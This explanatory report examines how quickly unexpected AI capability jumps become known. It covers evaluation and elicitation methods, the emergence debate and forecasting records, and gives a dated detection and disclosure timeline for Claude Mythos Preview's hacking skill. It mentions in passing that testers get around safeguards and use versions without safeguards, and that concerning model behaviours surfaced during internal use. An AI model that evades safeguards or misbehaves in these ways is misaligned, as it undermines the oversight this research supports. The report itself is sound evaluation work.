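# How quickly unexpected AI capability jumps come to light

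## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or surpasses the most capable ones of its day. Most current frontier models are large language models, which are neural networks that take in and return text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. These models can also write programs, or operate a computer when connected to software that allows it. A small number of companies build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A developer typically trains a model, saves copies along the way, tests them, has its own staff use a version, and then releases it to chosen partners or the public. After release, the developer keeps updating the model, and outsiders keep finding new ways to use it.

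Developers do not know in advance everything a model will be able to do, and occasionally one turns out to be much stronger at something than anyone forecast. Who can notice this depends on how far along the model is, because different people have access to it at different stages.

### Training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text and has the network guess, over and over, which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. If the network gave the correct token a probability p, it incurs a penalty of −log p. That penalty is zero for a guess that was certain and right, about 0.7 if the network thought the odds even, and about 4.6 if it gave the right token one chance in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower the average penalty over all N tokens of the text:

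L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the text was a mix of public internet pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Only the training team can observe a model during this stage, and most of what they observe is L. If L falls faster than they forecast, they can infer that the model predicts text unusually well, but they cannot tell from L what the model has learned that explains this.

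A freshly pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The aim is to maximise the average score over tasks the developer picked, such as programming problems with automatic checks. The team can now also examine success rates on each task and transcripts, the written records of what the model did. An engineer reading transcripts might well spot a trick that nobody taught the model, but there are far too many for people to read them all.

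Neither of these objectives specifies which skills to learn. A network can lower L by picking up French grammar, chess notation or the habits of C programmers, and the formula counts all these gains equally. Nobody lists the skills beforehand, and training produces a file of parameters without a list of what the model can do. Reinforcement learning gives staff some control because they choose the tasks and what earns reward, but the model may find its own method, which may carry over to tasks that nobody chose. For example, debugging a program and breaking into it both involve working out how it misbehaves on odd input. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its skill at finding security holes came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

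Developers can partly predict what a new model will be able to do. "Scaling laws", which are measured relationships between the computing power spent on training and the resulting performance, let them guess roughly how strong the next model will be overall. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute described using scaling laws to pick out systems worth testing, but acknowledged that the method could miss some. Anthropic also had early indications during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. It is harder to predict which specific skills a model will gain, how strong they will be, and when they will appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire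 new capabilities.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, called snapshots, along the way. One training effort can also produce different versions of the same model. Anthropic kept a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers want such a version because when a model refuses, they can't tell whether it knows the answer. Unless noted otherwise, the results in Anthropic's document come from the final snapshot, with safeguards. An ability may already have been present in a snapshot several weeks older, but the staff would know only if someone had tested that snapshot on the right task.

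### Testing

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. As in a driving test, the tester infers later performance from a short observation. Developers and outside testers usually begin with automated evaluations, in which a program poses hundreds of questions and grades the replies, because these are quick and cheap. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a US government testing center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) gives Scale's results for roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67% right. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill.

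A test like this measures only the skills that someone thought to test. A chemistry quiz, for example, won't show whether a model can break into computer systems. A low score is ambiguous even for the skill being tested, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model has but may not show at first. The AI Security Institute named several methods in 2024. Testers can reword the prompt (the input text), adjust settings such as "temperature" (which governs how varied the output is), train the model further on the kind of task in question, get around its safeguards, or add software. The institute thought it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated user might. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score,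 so they keep separate tasks for tuning and for measuring.

A scaffold is the software added around a model. By itself a model just returns text. A scaffold runs the commands that the model writes, shows it the results, stores notes for it and lets it try again. With this help, a model can sometimes complete tasks that it could not complete alone. The AI Security Institute often tests models and their scaffolds with "capture the flag" exercises, in which they have to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. Results depend heavily on the set-up, so a score applies to a model only as it was set up for that test. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise as things that substantially change a model's performance.

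One measure will come up often. METR, a nonprofit research organisation whose initials stand for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Suppose an apprentice plumber succeeds about half the time at jobs that take a master plumber two hours. His 50% time horizon is two hours, however long he takes over them himself. METR hires skilled professionals to time a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t:

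p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. In the 2025 paper, h was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer to the project about two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. On tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not apply to all kinds of work. A model's chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon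 does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also cautions that its present tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

When question banks don't cover an ability well, testers use expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand. The AI Security Institute distinguishes two approaches. Experts can work through the specified steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or set a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. An expert following a hunch can find something that nobody wrote a test for, but experts get through few subjects and usually try each scenario once. Testers also run uplift studies, which compare how well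 people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. In 2024, the institute's automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Surprising results then triggered closer study, which could last several weeks.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own teams test a model first and have the most access, including to the snapshots and the versions without safeguards. They also decide much of what the public reads about the results. Developers usually report a model's tests, abilities and risks in a document called a system card. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers many topics, including weapons-related knowledge, hacking, behaviour during training and ordinary test scores. Anthropic also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to that model and used their findings in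 its risk assessment.

METR, one of the outside groups that developers work with, measures a model's time horizon by running it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in total. The runs would take about a day if nothing broke, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR says that it skips some releases for lack of capacity and that its list of measured models is not a full record of the most capable ones.

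The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Companies give it access to leading models before release, so at least one government can learn of an ability before the public does.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, were still in effect, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations,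 some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's funding. It also lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The center may well learn of a new ability early without telling the public.

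### Use, release and afterwards

Testing continues after a model is first put to use. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before, or without, any release to customers. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems, and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. During internal deployment, much of the company can observe the model, not just a few test teams, and staff give it real work on real machines, sometimes for hours at a stretch. This brings out behaviour that a short review cannot. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that by Anthropic's own account the most concerning behaviours emerged only in this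 later, monitored use. However, what employees notice is haphazard, and outsiders learn of it only if the company shares it or somebody leaks it.

Some developers next give selected partners access to a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Partners bring their own code and expertise, and may discover abilities that matter in their work, but they are less likely to find others. Anthropic's terms restricted these partners to cybersecurity, so they would probably have missed an unexpected ability in chemistry.

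After general release, anyone with an account can use the model, and testers with no arrangement with the developer can run whatever evaluations they like. Some developers also publish the model's parameters (an "open-weight" release), which lets outsiders retrain it. People try a much wider variety of things with the model than they did before release. The developer can watch patterns of use on its own servers, but it can't see how people use an open-weight model on other machines.

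A model's capabilities can change after release. The developer may connect it to web search, let it take in more text at once, or train it further. Outsiders may publish a better scaffold or find a way of wording requests that gets much better answers without any change to the model's parameters. Anyone can discover such improvements, possibly long after the last official test. The AI Security Institute suggested in 2024 that testers should reassess models after changes made by either the developer or others.

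For any unexpected ability, we can ask how long it existed before someone had evidence of it and how much longer it took people outside the company to find out. We can also ask who noticed it first: the training staff, a tester, an employee using the model at work, a partner, or a member of the public with an account.

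## What counts as an unexpected capability jump

To measure how long an unexpected ability stays hidden, one must first decide what makes it unexpected. People who say that a model "jumped" can mean three things. Some mean that an ability rose sharply as models grew larger or trained for longer. Some mean that the newest model scored well above the trend of earlier models over time. Others mean that the result was far from what informed people had forecast. These often happen together, which is probably why people confuse them, but any one can happen alone.

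A model family's scores can rise sharply with scale even when another model already has the capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots scores on arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition, against the computing power used to train each model. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero at every size until 68 billion parameters, where scores rose sharply. But OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown the same pattern in 2020. LaMDA did not raise the best score any model had achieved, and its rise would have surprised few people who had seen GPT-3's results.

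A model's score can break from the trend over time without being unexpected. Suppose a developer has doubled its training budget every year and then announces that it will multiply the budget by ten. Its next model would probably score well above the level expected for its release date if the old trend had continued. But the score could still be exactly what scaling laws predict for the computing power used, so anyone who had read the announcement could have forecast it.

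Whether a model breaks a trend also depends on which trend one picks. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The first rate implies growth of about 2.8-fold in a year, and the second about 5.9-fold. A model that handled tasks four times as long as the previous year's best model could would be above the slower trend but below the faster one.

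Forecasters can also be surprised when progress continues on its existing trend. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, attributes the miss partly to forecasters not extending that trend. If that is right, extending it would have predicted some of the progress that surprised them.

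It seems best to reserve "capability jump" for a gain that is large compared with an earlier trend or informed forecasts, and to state which comparison is meant each time. A sharp rise in ability as models are scaled up is one possible cause of a jump. Such a rise matters for detection because, if abilities do arrive that way, tests on a smaller model don't indicate what the next one will do.

### Emergence

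Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise steeply past some size, so nobody can predict the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues found dozens of examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some prompting methods followed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, did not beat ordinary prompting until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

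The most instructive case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance when given one example first. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested training a differently built model of similar size. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later scored clearly above chance, showing that GPT-3's developers had been wrong to suspect the design.

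The size at which an ability appears varies between models. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, had scored at about chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. So a tester cannot assume that a new model lacks an ability just because older models of the same size lacked it.

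### The objection that harsh scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), accepted that the graphs looked sharp but blamed the scoring. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss that scaling laws describe. For illustration, they let the loss on each token fall as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

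Since the loss on a token is −log p, the chance p of getting that token right is exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the task needs an answer of k tokens and that the grader gives a point only if every one of them is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

P(whole answer right) = p^k

Tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones. Here is what it gives for an answer of ten tokens:

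| Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 40% | 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.45 | 64% | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 0.22 | 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next. Under the power law, each halving takes the same multiple of parameters, so the rows are evenly spaced on a graph with a logarithmic parameter axis. A grader who counts wrong tokens will record steady improvement, while one who accepts only perfect answers will record two models that fail and then a larger one that gets most answers right.

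Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They kept the models' outputs but scored them by "token edit distance", the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or swap to reach the correct answer. The sudden rise disappeared. They also asked many more questions, because a short test can miss a small success rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will score zero on a hundred-question test about nine times in ten. With enough questions, even the smallest models in the family scored above chance.

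"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results for some models. It found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. When the paper rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gave each option, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The paper also produced apparent new abilities in small image-processing networks by setting a strict cut-off for success.

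This is strong evidence about the cases examined, and Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They added that this improvement did not explain why scores later rose or let them predict at what model size the rise would come.

Other researchers have found sharp rises that survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked training snapshots on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type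 of network behind large language models, cannot solve at all with fewer than a certain number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small networks even on continuous measures. Results from small networks and artificial tasks may not tell us much about frontier models, but they do show that some sharp rises don't come from the choice of metric. This is compatible with the position of Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote that some claimed abilities looked like mirages and that models might still have emergent ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

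### What the objection leaves standing

Most people who use a model need the whole answer to be right. If a program for breaking into a computer needs ten correct steps and one is wrong, the break-in usually fails. The relevant column for that attacker is the one for all ten tokens, which rises from about 1% to 60% over three halvings of the loss. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance did not track exact matches closely on a word-unscrambling task, and suggested that people probably care about exact matches. So a model's usefulness can jump even when nothing inside it changed abruptly.

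The objection does offer a chance of early warning, because a tester who tracks the smooth measure can see improvement while the all-or-nothing score is still zero. But she must have chosen the right task beforehand, since gradual improvement in an untested skill goes unseen, and she needs correct answers to compare with. Some measures also require the probabilities that the model assigns, which an outsider may not be able to get. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling* proposes forecasting rises by sorting questions by difficulty and watching how the score curve for each group bends, but it recommends against relying on any single method.

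Repeated attempts make the all-or-nothing score even more misleading. The model in the second row of the table gets the whole answer right 1.2% of the time. A tester who runs the task six times has about a 93% chance of seeing no success and would then report that the model can't do it. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

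### Can dangerous abilities arise unpredictably and undetected?

The best-known policy argument built on these ideas is the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", described in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. A model's overall performance, measured by its loss, improves smoothly with more computing power, parameters and data, but specific abilities can improve quite suddenly. A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all, and people keep adding to its abilities after release. The paper concludes that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, so rules that do not require enough testing before release may fail to protect the public.

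Hardly anyone disputes that the loss falls smoothly, and Schaeffer and colleagues build on this. The claim that capabilities improve suddenly is weaker, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the debate about it. One of their own examples, unscrambling words, is usually scored by exact match. But the argument requires only that a model can routinely do a task that its predecessor had almost no chance of completing. The ten-token table shows how this can happen while everything underlying the score changes gradually.

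The claim that nobody can test everything holds up better, because it does not depend on how abilities grow. Regulators could instead test a short list of dangerous skills, such as hacking and helping to make weapons, and a smooth measure for each might give warning. This would miss dangers that nobody listed, and it would work only if the tests for the listed ones were sensitive enough. "Unpredictably" and "undetected" are also separate claims, because testers can detect an ability that nobody predicted if they test for it.

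### How good the forecasts have been

Anderljung and colleagues also pointed out that progress on AI tests had often outrun forecasts. The record since then is more mixed, and much depends on whom one asks.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) how well AI models would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

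A reader's comment under that report makes the miss look smaller. The hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means five problems, and the 14% forecast for 2026 means about two. At the time of the question, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two problems that no earlier model had. The median expert was still badly wrong about the score, but it's much less clear that programming ability jumped as much as the percentages suggest.

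The survey that missed on Cybench did better elsewhere. It had 421 respondents, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly a typical sample. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Test | Best score at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Actual result |
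|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1.0 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer chores | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

FrontierMath scores rose twentyfold, and the median forecast was off by less than a percentage point, although it must have helped that OpenAI's o3 had raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One such event doesn't make the forecast wrong, but Epoch AI thinks that respondents underestimated how much models could help people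 without expertise. Among the test scores, forecasts fell furthest short in hacking. A jump noticed late could do a lot of harm in either area, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Expertise does not seem to reliably prevent surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants between June and October 2022 and later scored them on 38 questions about risks. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The institute also reported in September 2025 that both groups had underestimated AI progress on MMLU and on tests of mathematics and reading.

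Forecasts can become outdated very quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits predictions its author made for the year in mid-January. By early March, the prediction for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. The author also thought the prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed, but decided on closer inspection that this was more ambiguous. Deciding whether a forecast has failed can take work, which is another reason to state forecasts in numbers.

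Some tests are too new to have a long-run trend that a result could break. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures how well a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.50% at release. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison, and far more on a different one. To call this climb a jump, one would need to show that it beat forecasts made in March, not just a general feeling that the test was hard.

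### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview is the hard case to classify, because in May 2026 people who had looked at the evidence still disagreed about whether it was a jump.

AISI tests models on a set of hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. It uses a model's success rates to calculate an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new results comparable, then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above the trends AISI had fitted, which had doubling times of eight months and 4.7 months. AISI said that it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

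Nobody knows how big the break was, because the tasks had become too easy to measure it. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The results probably understate the model's ability because of the token limit, but some of the human times are expert guesses, and a different set of long tasks might have been harder. To check that its 4.7-month trend didn't depend on one model, AISI left out each earlier model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

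AISI also has evidence from its "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack over many steps. The earlier snapshot it tested was the first AI system to finish a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later snapshot of the same model finished that range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Part of the gain came between two versions of one model, so even the date of this jump is unclear.

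In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to people alarmed by METR's graph, where Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours. He objected that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks, and that much of the recent progress probably came from tools and harnesses around the models. He also pointed to a graph by the writer Ramez Naam on which Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number. His objection about narrowness also applies to AISI's result, since hacking is one skill among many, but his objection to the 50% bar does not, since AISI uses 80%.

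Both can be right, because a general index dilutes a gain in one skill. If an index simply averaged ten skills, a model 20 points above trend in hacking and on trend in the other nine would be two points above trend overall, which could easily pass for noise. The real index is more complicated than an average. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to IQ and points out that the spacing of its scale depends on modelling assumptions. So "not far off trend" in index points doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in what a model can do.

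METR's software results fall in between. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons double every 4.2 months when Mythos Preview is excluded and every four months when it is included. This small difference fits Marcus's view, although adding one model can't change a fitted trend very much.

On this evidence, Mythos Preview was clearly above trend in hacking but not clearly so in general ability. Anthropic says the hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, so a plan to improve the model's coding was already a reason to watch its hacking. A government tracking only a general index that spring might well have concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

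## What it means for a capability to come to light

Different people learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do on different days. Anthropic's own testers had seen its hacking skill by the end of February 2026, readers of *Fortune* heard about it in late March, and METR did not add the model to its public chart until May. To say how quickly the jump came to light, one has to specify who had to know and what counts as knowing. At least eight dates could matter:

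1. The capability exists. A snapshot saved on this date could do the task if someone used it well, whether or not anybody tries.
2. Someone sees a hint, such as an odd transcript or a training score that rises faster than forecast.
3. A tester measures the capability and gets a success rate under a known set-up.
4. The developer grasps what the capability means.
5. Insiders use it in their own work.
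6. Outsiders learn of it. Partners, officials, reporters and the public usually do so on different days, so each has a separate date.
7. An independent body confirms it with its own tests.
8. A government acts on it, for example by restricting the model or ordering agencies to fix their software.

The order of these events can vary. Staff may use a model at work before anyone measures what it can do, and a government may act on a developer's claims without waiting for confirmation. Some of the events may never happen.

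A developer cannot directly observe when a capability arises, but can narrow down the date by running the same test on several saved snapshots of the model. If the snapshot from 1 March fails and the one from 15 March passes, the capability probably arose in between, though the earlier snapshot may have failed because of poor elicitation. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological weapons tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview. Its expert red teaming and uplift studies took longer, so it ran those on an earlier snapshot, and the automated scores made it confident that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. Any capabilities the experts found therefore existed some time before the model was finished.

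It is also hard to date when a developer understands what its model can do. Anthropic acknowledged finding oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating its models. Mythos Preview also scored so high on many of the company's most objective tests that they no longer showed the limits of its ability. Staff had to rely more on trends and on the impressions of colleagues who had used the model, and two people with the same results could easily draw different conclusions. Decisions are easier to date, so a practical marker is the first decision that the finding changed, such as a delayed release.

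Outsiders can learn of a capability without being able to confirm it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed its findings responsibly, but objected that the public had little information with which to evaluate them. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while its previous flagship model produced two. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims, and they did not know how often Mythos Preview had wrongly flagged code as vulnerable.

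### Detection delay and disclosure delay

Eight dates make 28 possible pairs, but two intervals do most of the work:

detection delay = (date the first person holds evidence) − (date the capability exists)

disclosure delay to X = (date X learns of the capability) − (date the first person holds evidence)

Suppose a snapshot saved on 1 March can imitate a stranger's writing well enough to fool the stranger's family. An engineer discovers this on 10 March. Her company tells the government on 20 March and the public on 30 April. The detection delay is nine days. The disclosure delay is ten days for the government and 51 days for the public, so the public learns of the capability 60 days after it arose.

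"Evidence" here means an observation that would be unlikely if the model lacked the capability. Anthropic's early signs of strong general capabilities were a good reason to test for hacking skill, but they weren't evidence of it, because a model can get much better at mathematics and writing without getting better at breaking into computers.

The two delays have different causes and remedies. Developers can shorten the detection delay by testing earlier, more often or more skilfully, but this doesn't help outsiders if the results stay inside the company. The disclosure delay depends on what staff report, what the company publishes and what leaks. A developer that tests every snapshot thoroughly but publishes once a year would have a short detection delay and a long disclosure delay.

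### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has not said on which day of Mythos Preview's training the early indications appeared, and its account of the release decision gives no date for the first test of the model's hacking skill.

Two accounts from people who tested Anthropic's Mythos model give a rough idea of how quickly its capabilities came to light. Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI* quotes Logan Graham, who heads a 15-person team that attacks Anthropic's own models, as telling Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, tried to see what trouble Mythos could cause one February evening, just after Anthropic had made it available for internal review. He was staggered by what it could do, according to the opening of Bloomberg's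 report, which appears in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

If "internal review" means the internal release of 24 February, Carlini had his evidence within four days of it. But the phrase could mean an earlier stage, and neither account gives an exact date. Both men also work for Anthropic in some capacity, and they spoke after the company had decided to present the model as a breakthrough.

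The public learned of the model's capabilities by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune* on 26 March, reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders access first. Anthropic blamed the exposure on human error and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model. Since Anthropic had built its release plan around the model's hacking ability, it must have recognised how important that ability was by 26 March at the latest.

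Here are the main dates, counted from the start of wide internal use:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Anthropic sees early indications of very strong general capabilities | – |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version widely | 0 |
| 26 March | *Fortune* reports the leaked draft | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card | 42 |
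| April | AISI reports the results of its own hacking tests | roughly 6 to 9 weeks |
| 8 May | METR adds an early version of the model to its time-horizon chart | 73 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases successors called Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its first public release of a model in the Mythos class | 105 |
| By 12 June | Both successors are unavailable again, amid a US government move to restrict access | 108 |

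The public learned of the model through the leak 12 days before the official announcement. Anthropic might have announced it earlier or later had the draft stayed private, so it's hard to know how much difference the leak made.

The dates for AISI and METR are publication dates, and both organisations knew earlier. Given how long its measurements take, METR must have had access by about the start of May, and quite possibly much earlier. AISI confirmed that Anthropic's claims had some substance, but in measured terms, calling the model a step up when hacking performance was already improving rapidly.

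It's unclear when Anthropic first told a government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the company was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely, so the first warning came on or before that day. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that in mid-April a company official said Anthropic had briefed NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but did not say when. Around the same time, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported a similar confirmation from co-founder Jack Clark. We know from these statements that briefings happened, but not how long officials had waited for them.

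Parts of a government can learn about a model at different times, so even a known briefing date wouldn't settle when "the government" knew. CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, still had no access to the model on 21 April, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It received full access about a week before a June report by Defense One (2026). The chief information officers of federal agencies attended briefings on 7 and 8 May, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended one in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Some officials heard about the model before the public announcement, while CISA, which had the most obvious need for it, couldn't try it until about two months after the first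 reported warnings.

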